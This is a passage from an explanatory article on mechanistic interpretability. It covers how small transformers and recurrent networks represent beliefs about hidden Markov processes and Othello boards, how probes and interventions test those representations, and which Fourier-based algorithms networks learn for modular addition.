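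The architecture also explains why the last layer can lack a representation of the hidden state. Later positions use lower-layer activations from earlier positions, but the last layer's output at a position affects only the prediction made there, so it can omit distinctions that don't matter for the next token.

### Several hidden processes at once

A belief over many hidden states could take more numbers to represent than a network has. For example, two independent Mess3 processes have nine joint states, so a general belief over them takes eight numbers. But because the processes are independent, an observer's joint belief is the product of a separate belief about each one. Each of these takes two numbers, so four are enough. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers use this smaller representation.

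Five three-dimensional processes, three of them Mess3, ran in parallel, and their outputs were merged into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data marks a token as having five parts. The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while the five separate beliefs together vary in only 10.

Linear regression recovered all five separate beliefs accurately, but a linear probe could do this whether the network represented the beliefs separately or jointly, because each separate belief is a sum of entries of the joint one. The researchers therefore counted how many dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations. They found 11, close to the 10 expected for separate beliefs and far below the 135 expected for the joint belief. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

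The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, and this uncertainty links the five beliefs, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and the activations only later spread into more dimensions. The researchers interpret this as an inductive bias towards representing the parts separately. A simpler explanation may be that tracking the beliefs separately provides most of the improvement in loss, so gradient descent finds that solution first.

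In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended the test to processes that influence each other. Two simulated agents take turns, and each one's output is the other's input. If an observer sees both outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the agents, those beliefs stay independent. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. When the agents swapped roles, however, the probe scored at least 0.83 even on the untrained network. Training raised this to at least 0.998, which greatly reduced the unexplained variation.

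The same theory also predicts, less obviously, that a network with less information should need more dimensions. If the observer sees only one agent's outputs, the two beliefs become linked, and in the example that Ehrlich and colleagues analysed, the exact belief grows from 8 dimensions to 22. They trained networks on five versions of this process. Capturing 95% of the variance took 16 dimensions on average with both agents visible, and 27 or 28 with one hidden. Hiding an agent increased the number of dimensions in all ten comparisons, but the difference disappeared when they used a cutoff of 80%.

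### Evidence about a common cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) looks more closely at how a network stores the strength of a belief. Each sequence consists of groups of three tokens. A "parent" is plus or minus at random, and each of two "children" copies it with probability p. The three tokens appear in random order, so the network sometimes has to infer the parent from its children. Each of three contexts has its own symbols and its own value of p.

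If p = 0.8, the parent is plus with probability 0.8 given one plus child and 0.94 given two. The second child doubles the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the parent is plus to the probability that it is not.

The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 parameters, and compared the average activations for different pairs of tokens. After the attention step, one coordinate indicates plus or minus, and it is near zero if one child is plus and the other is minus. But the coordinate is no larger after two plus children than after one, because attention averages the tokens instead of adding them.

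The missing factor comes mostly from the final normalization step, which divides the residual vector by its size. The vector is shorter after two children because the parts that mark which variables have appeared partly cancel in the average, so the division enlarges the belief. Before this step, the log-odds depend on the value along the direction multiplied by the number of children seen. A linear probe for the log-odds would therefore fail there, even though the activations contain all the information needed to compute them.

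This mechanism also worked, though less accurately, in a context where the parent was never scored after both children during training. The vector shrank only 67% as much there as in the other contexts, so two children provided less than twice the evidence of one.

### The board inside Othello networks

The best-known probes of this kind, which Li and colleagues trained in 2022, predate most of the work on belief states. They classify each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty from the activations of the researchers' Othello networks. The moves in Othello determine the board exactly, so the belief state is the board itself. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

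| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, did much better than the linear probe on the trained networks but no better on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained networks represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

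This second conclusion depended on how they had labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes worked well with these labels.

To see why the labels matter, suppose an activation is +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's disc ("theirs"). Then +1 means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn. Averaged over both cases, the activation has no linear relationship with colour, so a linear probe can't recover colour from it. Adding a second activation that marks whose turn it is doesn't help, because colour is the product of the two and a linear map can't multiply its inputs. A nonlinear probe can recover colour from the two activations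 because it can multiply them. The "mine or theirs" coding is also convenient for predicting moves, since the same rule then works for both players.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the activations at the latest position in the sequence by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this in the layers above, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and concluded that the representation can control the output, at least in certain situations. Nanda and colleagues achieved the same kind of control by simply adding a vector that changes "mine" to "theirs".

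### When a probe finds information the network does not use

Even a successful probe leaves open whether training put the information there and whether the rest of the network uses it.

Control tasks address the first problem. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced them in 2019, trained the same kind of probe to predict random labels. If the probe predicts random labels nearly as well as real ones, its success comes from its capacity to memorize. The shuffled fractal is a similar check. Neither check replaces the comparison with raw tokens or an untrained network.

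In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a single-author preprint, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens, under three conditions that differed in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777. But when he measured the error as a KL divergence, trained and untrained networks scored almost the same, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens beat both. An untrained transformer mixes the recent tokens at random without erasing them, and in these processes recent tokens contain most of the evidence about the state.

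This is more a reason for caution about probe scores than evidence that transformers don't learn beliefs. X trained each network on just 1,200 sequences and stopped once its loss was within 0.02 of the optimum, so the networks may not have learned much about the finer differences between contexts. Ehrlich and colleagues trained theirs much longer and found a clear gain over untrained networks.

Interventions address the second problem. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. The output moved about 98% of the way to the prediction an exact observer would make with the new belief. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, as expected.

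Reversing the probe did not reliably show which activations to change. Ehrlich and colleagues report that probes sometimes pick out directions that reflect the belief but have little effect on the output. The researchers instead fitted a second regression that predicts the activations from the beliefs. Even then, the edits failed in two of their setups, both involving a process called the simple nonunifilar source, and they do not know why. In one case, the output ended up farther from the target than with no edit.

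Mohammadpour and Franke tested how an edit affects two predictions at once. If p = 0.8 and an edit raises the probability of a plus parent to 0.8, the probability that the unseen second child is plus should rise to 0.68. Adding to the belief coordinate shifted both predictions together, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence than a change in one output, because a direction that only favoured the plus parent's token would not be expected to change the second child's probability by the right amount.

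Predicting the result before looking is a further safeguard, because an experimenter who searches through many possible variables will eventually find one that a probe can read. Shai and colleagues predicted the fractal in advance, and Ehrlich and colleagues predicted that hiding an agent would raise the number of dimensions. But these predictions come from the theory of optimal prediction, so they apply to any network that stores exact beliefs, regardless of how it computes them.

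### From encoded states to transitions

Even if a network encodes the belief and changing it changes the prediction correctly, the network could still update the belief by any rule that gives the right answers. Ehrlich and colleagues edited the activations after the last layer, at the last position. Only the final normalization and the output matrix come after that point, so the experiment tests how the network turns a belief into a prediction, not how it formed the belief.

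A better test of the update would edit the belief at one position and measure the prediction after the next token. In a recurrent network that stores its past only in this belief, the edit must carry over to the next step. A transformer can compute the new belief from the original tokens, so the edit might have no effect one step later, even though the network used the belief at the edited position. The update rule can also differ from the textbook one. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks average the evidence from two children and then rescale it, whereas an observer following the textbook rule would add it.

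X tried to recover the transitions from the activations. He sorted the activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state, using the true states of some sequences. On new sequences, he counted how often the activations moved from cluster i to cluster j and compared these frequencies with the process's true transition probabilities. The table gives the average KL divergence, where lower is better.

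| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first condition, three of the four states usually emit a token of their own. Sorting activations by the latest token therefore nearly recovers the states, and training adds almost nothing. Only the middle condition shows a clear benefit from training. In that condition, replacing an activation with a cluster's average also moved the output towards the predictions for the matching state, while using the average of a wrong cluster did not.

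X interprets the third condition as a case where a description in terms of four discrete states fails. But his networks may not have learned the process. With the token probabilities he used, even knowing the hidden state perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.019 compared with predicting from fixed token frequencies. This is less than the 0.02 margin he allowed, so a network that ignored its context could have passed.

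Even with better training, the transition counts could not show how the network tracks the hidden state. The sequences come from the HMM, so any labels that follow the hidden state closely will have roughly its transition frequencies, whether they come from a lookup table, a recurrent update or an attention layer. The counts also combine all the tokens, whereas the belief update uses a different operator for each token. X does not claim that the transformer's computation is a Markov chain over four states.

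## Finding transition operators in the weights

The probes and edits described so far do not show how a network moves from one belief to the next. For a process with hidden states, the most detailed answer comes from the single-layer transformer that Piotrowski and colleagues trained on Mess3, because theory predicts what several of the transformer's parts should look like.

The exact belief comes from a product of operators, but an attention layer can only form a weighted sum. Position d receives the sum of A_{d,s} v_s over all positions s up to d, where A_{d,s} is an attention weight and v_s is the OV circuit's output at position s. In the first layer, v_s depends only on the token at s and its position.

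### One correction per token

Piotrowski and colleagues asked what the best belief would be under this restriction. Their answer starts from the stationary distribution π and adds a separate correction for each token:

```
r_d = π + Σ_{s=1..d} [ b(z_s) T^(d−s) − π ]
```

Here z_s is the token at position s, and b(z_s) is the belief an observer would hold after seeing only that token. T^(d−s) is the summed operator T raised to the power d − s, which accounts for the hidden moves since position s without using the tokens that came with them. Simplex (2025), the research group two of the researchers belong to, describes the result as the belief of an observer who can only add up contributions from individual positions.

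In Mess3, each multiplication by T shrinks a correction by the fading rate derived earlier, 1 − 3x = 0.55. The correction for a 0 is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) when it has just appeared, 0.55 times that one step later, and 0.3025 times that after two steps. For three 0s, the belief in state 1 is

```
0.333 + 0.267 × (1 + 0.55 + 0.3025) = 0.827
```

The table compares this constrained belief with the exact one.

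| Tokens so far | Constrained belief | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0, 0 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 |
| ten 0s | 0.924, 0.038, 0.038 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 |
| 0, 1 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.464, 0.472, 0.064 | 0.441, 0.412, 0.147 |

The constrained belief overshoots after repeated 0s because each 0 contributes as if it were the only evidence. An exact observer who has already seen a 0 partly expects the next one, so learns less from it.

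The main text of the February 2025 preprint defines the one-token belief differently. It rescales each row of T^(0) to add up to one and then averages the rows, which gives 0.522 for state 1 after a single 0. This average ignores that state 1 leads to a 0 more often than the other states do, so it isn't the probability of state 1 given a 0. An appendix gives the Bayesian form used here. In Mess3, the two versions of the correction differ only in length, by a factor of about 0.71, so the choice doesn't affect the predicted directions or rate of decay.

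### What the attention layer should look like

Suppose that a linear map f takes the residual stream after attention to the constrained belief, measured from π. Write c(z) for the correction b(z) − π. Matching the two sums term by term gives, for every earlier position s,

```
A_{d,s} f(v_s) = 0.55^(d−s) c(z_s)
```

The vector v_s is the same for every later position that receives it, so all of the decay has to come from the attention weights, which should fall by a factor of 0.55 per step. The OV vectors for a given token should all lie along c(z), which points to that token's corner of the belief triangle. If the next position attends strongly to a token, that token's vector should be shorter.

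The newest token contributes to the residual stream twice, first through its embedding and then through its attention to itself. These two contributions must add up to c(z), so the embedding should lie along the same line as the OV vector.

Attention weights must also add up to one at each position, and it isn't obvious that all these conditions can hold at once. They can. One pattern that satisfies them exactly is:

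| Receiving position | Weight on 1 | on 2 | on 3 | on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | | |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.450 | |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.450 |

From position 2 onwards, each token attends to itself with weight 0.45, and the weights in each column are multiplied by 0.55 from one row to the next. The OV vector for a 0 is c(0) at position 1 and c(0)/0.45, or (0.593, −0.296, −0.296), at every later position. The embeddings are zero in the plane of the triangle. For the sequence 0, 0, the first token contributes 0.55 c(0) and the second contributes c(0). This gives the correct belief in state 1, 0.333 + 1.55 × 0.267 = 0.747.

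### How well the predictions matched

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate network on about 15 million tokens for each choice of α and x, and recorded each network's activations on every sequence of up to ten tokens. The results below are for α = 0.6 and x = 0.15.

| Part of the network | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Fall by 0.55 per step, regardless of the tokens | Close match, with almost no dependence on the tokens |
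| OV directions | One per token, pointing to the corners of a triangle | Three clear clusters at the corners |
| OV lengths | Shorter where the next position attends more | Matches, with the vectors at position 1 much the shortest |
| Embeddings | Parallel to the OV vectors | Parallel everywhere, with the predicted length from position 3 on but the wrong sign at positions 1 and 2 |
| Residual stream after attention | The fractal formed by the constrained beliefs | Close match |

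In the last result, the constrained beliefs form a different fractal from the exact ones. After the MLP, the residual stream has the geometry of the exact beliefs, which Shai and colleagues found earlier. If the network computed the exact belief in a single step, there would be no reason for the other fractal to appear before the MLP.

The researchers do not know why the first two embeddings have the wrong sign, but the mismatch may be minor. According to the theory, the embedding at position 1 is c(z) times 1 − 0.55/A_{2,1}, where A_{2,1} is the attention weight from the second position to the first. The embedding's sign therefore depends on whether A_{2,1} is above or below 0.55, and a small error in the attention pattern is enough to reverse it.

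The agreement is somewhat less impressive than the table suggests. The predicted lengths of the OV vectors and embeddings depend on attention weights, which the theory does not fully determine. This part of the experiment therefore tests whether the components fit together, not whether the HMM alone predicts each one. The researchers had also noticed that attention decayed at about 1 − 3x before they assumed that the layer computes constrained beliefs, so the rate was not a blind prediction. Most of the comparisons are between pictures, with no single measure of error for scoring a rival theory in the same way.

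The match with the fractal was good for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range. Simplex also says that the theory fits these activations well but not perfectly. Piotrowski and colleagues leave a full explanation of the deviations to later work, but part of the reason may be that the constrained belief stops being a probability distribution when tokens are very informative. At α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the setting of the original fractal experiment, the constrained "belief" in state 1 after two 0s is 1.29, while the exact value is 0.97. For x = 0.15, the constrained beliefs stay inside the triangle for all sequences only if α is between about 0.18 and 0.63. This is close to the range where the theory worked, though the researchers don't tie that range to one value of x, and a network's activations don't have to stay inside the triangle.

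### When evidence changes sign

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that when x is above 1/3, which makes 1 − 3x negative, a symbol's effect on the belief will change sign at each step. At x = 0.5, the process always leaves its current state and moves to one of the other two with equal probability, so evidence that it is in state 1 now is evidence against state 1 one step later. With α = 0.6, a single 0 should contribute +0.267 to the belief in state 1 at first, then −0.133, +0.067 and −0.033 at the next three steps.

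One attention head cannot do this, because its attention weights can't be negative and the vector it copies from a token is the same at every distance. The direction of that vector can't alternate with position either, because the token and position vectors are added together before the OV circuit acts on them.

Two heads can split the computation if their OV vectors point in opposite directions. One head attends to tokens an even number of steps back and adds their corrections, and the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back and subtracts theirs. Within each head, the attention weights should fall to a quarter of their value with every two steps back.

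Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in networks with two heads. The heads' OV vectors pointed to opposite sides of the triangle, and their combined effect alternated as predicted. A network with one head had an incomplete belief geometry and made worse predictions. Across the settings they tried, one layer with two heads was enough to bring predictions close to the correct probabilities.

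This is better evidence for the theory than the decay alone. Networks might learn to attend more to recent tokens for many reasons. It is much harder to see why a network would need a second head just when an eigenvalue of the hidden process becomes negative, unless its attention layer was computing something close to this sum.

### Which findings came from the weights

Only some of these results are strictly weight tests. With three tokens and ten positions, the first layer can receive only 30 different input vectors. The embeddings and OV vectors for all 30 can be computed from the network's parameters without running it on a sequence. However, the researchers used activations to choose the plane in which to compare these vectors with the triangle.

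They measured the decay from attention patterns on actual inputs. A weight test of the QK circuit would calculate the attention scores from W_Q, W_K and the 30 input vectors. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a decay factor of 0.55 per step means the score should fall by about 0.6 for each step back, except at the first position. In a single-layer network the two methods should agree, because its parameters fix the attention pattern for every input. In a deeper network, the input to later attention layers depends on the whole context, and the patterns could show the expected decay on the tested sequences for other reasons.

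The researchers describe the MLP's effect as a smooth warping that stretches and compresses parts of the first fractal until it becomes the second, but they did not derive this warping from the MLP's weights.

The last row of the table of beliefs suggests that the MLP's task is harder than that. After 1, 1, 1, 0 the constrained belief slightly favours state 2, and after 0, 0, 0, 1 it is (0.472, 0.464, 0.064), which slightly favours state 1. In each case the exact belief favours the other state, whose token came last. The two constrained beliefs differ by less than 0.01 in every entry, so the MLP would have to swap two points that almost coincide, which would be hard to do by smoothly warping the triangle alone. The MLP may also use the identity of the latest token, since the residual stream isn't limited to the plane of the triangle. At this setting, two principal components (the directions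 in which the activations vary most) account for 89% of the variance after attention, and a third brings this to 99%.

The attention layer's weights contain traces of the process, but not the operators T^(0), T^(1) and T^(2). The layer has learned how each token affects an observer who has seen no earlier tokens, and it has learned the eigenvalue 0.55 of the summed operator T. The layer's sum doesn't use the eigenvalues of T^(0), so a search for them would have failed on this network even though it predicts Mess3 well.

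The theory also depends on single tokens being informative. Consider the process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. An observer who doesn't know the position in the cycle learns something about the current state from the latest token, but one step later that token alone gives no information about the new state. Every correction from an earlier token is therefore zero, and the constrained belief depends only on the latest token. A network that predicts this process has to combine tokens before it can use them, which a sum of separate corrections can't do. In the published version of the Mess3 work, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to several layers and show that later layers refine the result of the first, but a general theory would also need to cover processes like the exclusive-or one.

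### Recurrent networks that switch by accumulating noise

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, looked inside recurrent networks that reproduce the statistics of HMMs. They found something quite different from a transition table, even though a recurrent network might seem better suited to one because it updates its state one step at a time.

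Their networks generate sequences instead of predicting them. At each step the network receives random Gaussian noise and no tokens. It computes

```
h_t = ReLU(W_hh h_{t−1} + W_ih x_t)
```

where h_t is its state, x_t is the noise, and W_hh and W_ih are learned matrices. A third matrix turns the state into scores for three possible outputs, and the network samples one of them. The researchers trained it by comparing batches of its sequences with batches from the HMM, using a measure of how far one collection is from the other (the *Sinkhorn divergence*). They tried states of 50, 150 and 200 units, and concentrated on networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

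The simplest of their HMMs has two hidden states, one that almost always emits output 1 and one that almost always emits output 3. At each step the process changes state with probability 0.05. A network could imitate it by having two stable points, one for each state, and jumping between them at random.

The trained network has only one stable point. Without noise, its activity settles there from every starting state the researchers tried. With noise, the activity moves around a closed loop in one direction, passing slowly through two regions and quickly between them. The network mostly produces output 1 in one slow region and output 3 in the other.

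Two sets of three units, which the researchers call *kick neurons*, start the fast movements. While the activity is in a slow region, the input to the relevant kick neurons is well below zero, so the ReLU keeps their output at zero. As the activity drifts towards the edge of the region, their input approaches zero, and a little noise can switch them on. The move to the other region is then almost deterministic. When the researchers restarted the network from the same point with different noise, the paths spread out if that point was in a slow region but stayed close together if it was in a fast one.

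The matrix W_hh shows how the network accumulates the noise. Two larger populations, about 70 units in total, each excite their own members and inhibit the other population. Each population also excites one set of kick neurons and inhibits the other. The kick neurons likewise excite members of their own set and inhibit those in the other set.

Torre and colleagues tested this finding from the weights with interventions. When they silenced a set of kick neurons or removed the noise reaching the corresponding population, the activity stayed trapped in its current region. When they doubled either one, the activity overshot the other region. The network kept switching when they altered the noise reaching units outside these populations, so these effects were not a general result of disturbing the network.

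The switching probability of 0.05 therefore results from the strength of the noise, how fast the populations accumulate it, and the threshold of the kick neurons. No single entry in W_hh encodes this probability, and an experimenter would not find it by searching the matrix for a two-by-two transition table in any basis.

The number of slow regions doesn't reliably match the number of hidden states either. Torre and colleagues also used chains of three, four and five states whose output probabilities change gradually from one end to the other. The networks trained on these chains did not form more slow regions. Instead, the output matrix changed so that positions along the loop gave intermediate probabilities. For an HMM with three fully connected states and another with four states in a ring, the networks did form several loops, each joining a pair of slow regions by the same mechanism.

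It is less clear that the networks reproduce the HMMs exactly. In the two-state process, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the process has been there, so the length of a stay varies widely, with an average of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 19.5. A mechanism that slowly accumulates noise until it crosses a threshold would tend to produce more regular stays, and the researchers describe the switching as quasi-periodic. Their checks include how often each output occurs, how often the output changes and which output follows which. A network with the right average length of stay could pass all three with the wrong distribution of lengths. They also compared whole sequences, which is a more sensitive test, but comparing the distributions of stay lengths would settle the question directly.

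The contrast with Mess3 is also partly due to the task. A network that predicts tokens has to infer the hidden state from them and benefits from keeping a belief about that state. Torre and colleagues' networks receive no tokens and have nothing to infer, so they only have to behave like the process. Their weights show that a network can imitate an HMM without storing its transition probabilities, but not how a recurrent network would compute beliefs.

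### Transition matrices stored in attention weights

In some tasks, a transition matrix appears in the weights almost entry by entry. These tasks use *Markov chains* in which each token depends directly on an earlier token, and the position of that earlier token is hidden.

Nichani, Damian and Lee studied a version of this problem in 2024. According to the summary of their result in *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), transformers trained on such sequences learn circuits that capture the causal structure, meaning which earlier tokens each token depends on. The networks then estimate the transition probabilities from the input sequence, so their weights need to store the dependency graph but not the probabilities.

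D'Angelo and colleagues reversed this arrangement. They kept the transition matrix P fixed and varied the *lag*, the distance between a token and the one it depends on, from sequence to sequence. In one sequence each token might depend on the token just before it, and in another on the token three places back. The network has to work out the lag from the context, but it can store P in its weights.

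They show how a transformer with three attention layers can do this. The first layer's attention matrix contains the logarithm of P. When the current token is b, the score for an earlier token a is log P(a, b), the log-probability that a leads to b. A positional term limits attention to the possible lags. Softmax then turns the logarithms back into probabilities and normalizes them.

For example, suppose there are two tokens, A and B. A leads to A with probability 0.9, and B leads to A with probability 0.3. The sequence so far is A, B, A, and the lag is either 1 or 2. For the final A, the score is log 0.3 for lag 1, since the token just before it is B, and log 0.9 for lag 2. After the softmax, the attention weights are 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 and 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. If both lags were equally likely beforehand, these weights equal the probabilities that the token was generated with each lag. The second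 layer collects such values from across the sequence, and the third uses them to choose which token to copy when predicting the next one.

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so D'Angelo and colleagues compared the constructed network with trained ones to see whether training finds them. The trained networks performed equally well and had similar attention patterns, while attention-only networks with two layers could not solve the task. Like the decay in the Mess3 network, this is indirect evidence about the weights, since different matrices can produce similar attention patterns on data.

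*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) later compared the matrices as well, in an experiment where the hidden part of the process is harder to infer. The lag is chosen at random for every token, and the lag probabilities vary between sequences. The network has to estimate these probabilities from a single sequence, while the transition matrix stays fixed.

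Their construction again uses the log transition matrix as the first layer's attention matrix. This layer calculates how likely each lag was to have produced each token, and the second layer adds up these values for each lag. The third layer multiplies each lag's average value by a learned constant, weights the lag in proportion to the exponential of the result, and uses these weights to mix the lags' predictions. This amounts to one step of *mirror descent*, a standard method for gradually improving a set of probabilities. D'Angelo and Flammarion report that networks trained from scratch closely matched the construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned transition matrices.

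D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the three-layer calculation is a first-order approximation to the best possible predictor. They also find that deeper networks perform about as well as several steps of mirror descent. As with Mess3, the architecture seems to determine which approximation the network learns.

The matrix is unusually easy to find in this work, partly because the constructions use a *disentangled transformer*. This network has no MLPs, represents each token by its own coordinate and keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. It also has a single attention matrix in place of the query and key matrices. These choices remove most of the changes of basis that hide an operator in an ordinary transformer, where one would have to multiply the combined query–key matrix by the token embeddings on both sides to get a table with one row and one column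 per token.

The processes also differ. Each row and column of P stands for a visible token, so the network can look up an entry directly from the two tokens it compares. In Mess3, the rows and columns of T^(0) stand for hidden states, which never appear in the input, so the network can't look up an entry such as 0.42 from a pair of tokens.

Even here, the attention matrix determines each column of P only up to a constant factor, because softmax is unaffected when all the scores for a given current token rise by the same amount. We can usually recover these factors by requiring each row of P to add up to one. If P is invertible, only one set of factors meets this requirement.

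## Equal predictions from different algorithms: modular addition and linear regression

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. The task has no hidden states, and each pair of numbers has one right answer. But more than one algorithm computes that answer, so researchers have used the task to see whether a network's weights reveal which algorithm it learned.

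### Waves in the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call *grokking*.

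To find out how the trained network adds, they took a discrete Fourier transform of its embedding matrix, which has one vector for each number from 0 to 112. The transform expresses each coordinate of these vectors as a sum of waves, where a wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were large in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

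They also multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the network's final matrix. The product gives each neuron's direct effect on the logit of each possible answer, which is the answer's score before the softmax. This product is almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the same five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the product's norm.

These weights suggest an algorithm. Let w = 2πk/113 for one of the five frequencies. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and the attention and MLP layers combine them:

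```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
```

The output matrices then multiply cos(w(a + b)) by cos(wc) and sin(w(a + b)) by sin(wc) and add the products, which gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is largest when c is the right answer.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. But the same wrong answer scores −0.99 at k = 35 and −0.42 at k = 52. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

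To check the middle step, Nanda and colleagues used the output weights to pick out ten combinations of neurons and measured their activations on all inputs. The predicted waves in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in each. They then replaced or removed parts of the network:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
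| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten combinations the network did worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably. These ablations are strong evidence that the network's answers depend on the waves, and that most of what is missing from the explanation is noise.

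The waves also appeared before the network could correctly answer pairs it had not been trained on. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the training and test losses hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies from the scores increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. The network was therefore already replacing its memorized answers with the general method.

But periodic weights don't guarantee that a network can add. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an experiment in which very noisy training labels left networks answering only 0.40% of questions correctly. The experimenters extracted the phases of the waves in the weights (how far each wave is shifted) and used them to build idealized networks, which scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. The weights clearly contained most of the information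 needed for the algorithm, but the trained networks could not carry it out, and the experimenters supplied the clean waves in the idealized ones.

Nanda and colleagues' ablations show that the MLP's activations contain waves in a + b, but not how its ReLU neurons produce them from separate waves in a and b. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues make this criticism in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024).

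### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two different algorithms in transformers they trained to add modulo 59. Some of the transformers had ordinary attention, while others had constant attention weights, so their attention layer could only add up what it received from the two numbers.

In both kinds of network, the embeddings usually place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of a and b using the two identities above. This requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do this because the attention weights depend on the input and multiply the vectors that the layer copies.

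With constant attention, the natural alternative is to average the two points. The formula for a sum of two cosines, and the matching one for sines, give their midpoint:

```
cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )
```

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this the *pizza* algorithm.

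The network still has to double the angle and ignore the sign of the factor in front, which can put the midpoint on either side of the centre. Absolute values do both, and two ReLU neurons can compute one. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The size of the midpoint's horizontal coordinate minus the size of its vertical one is therefore about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). Doing the same with axes rotated by 45 degrees gives the sine. The score for answer c is then approximately

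```
|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. For modulus 12 and frequency 1, four pairs that add up to 8 show its effect:

| Pair | Clock: score for 8 | Clock: score for 7 or 9 | Pizza: score for 8 | Pizza: score for 7 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
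| 2, 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1, 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and the pizza algorithm gives no signal. The same happens with any two numbers that differ by 6.

The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied partly compensated for this. For each main circle, its embeddings contained a second circle with twice the frequency. The midpoint on the second circle already has the full angle w(a+b), and its score is −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)), without an absolute value. For 1 and 7, the factor −cos(w(a−b)) is 1, so the second circle gives the right answer its full score where the main circle fails. The second circle would not work alone, because when a = b the factor is −1 and the right answer gets the lowest score.

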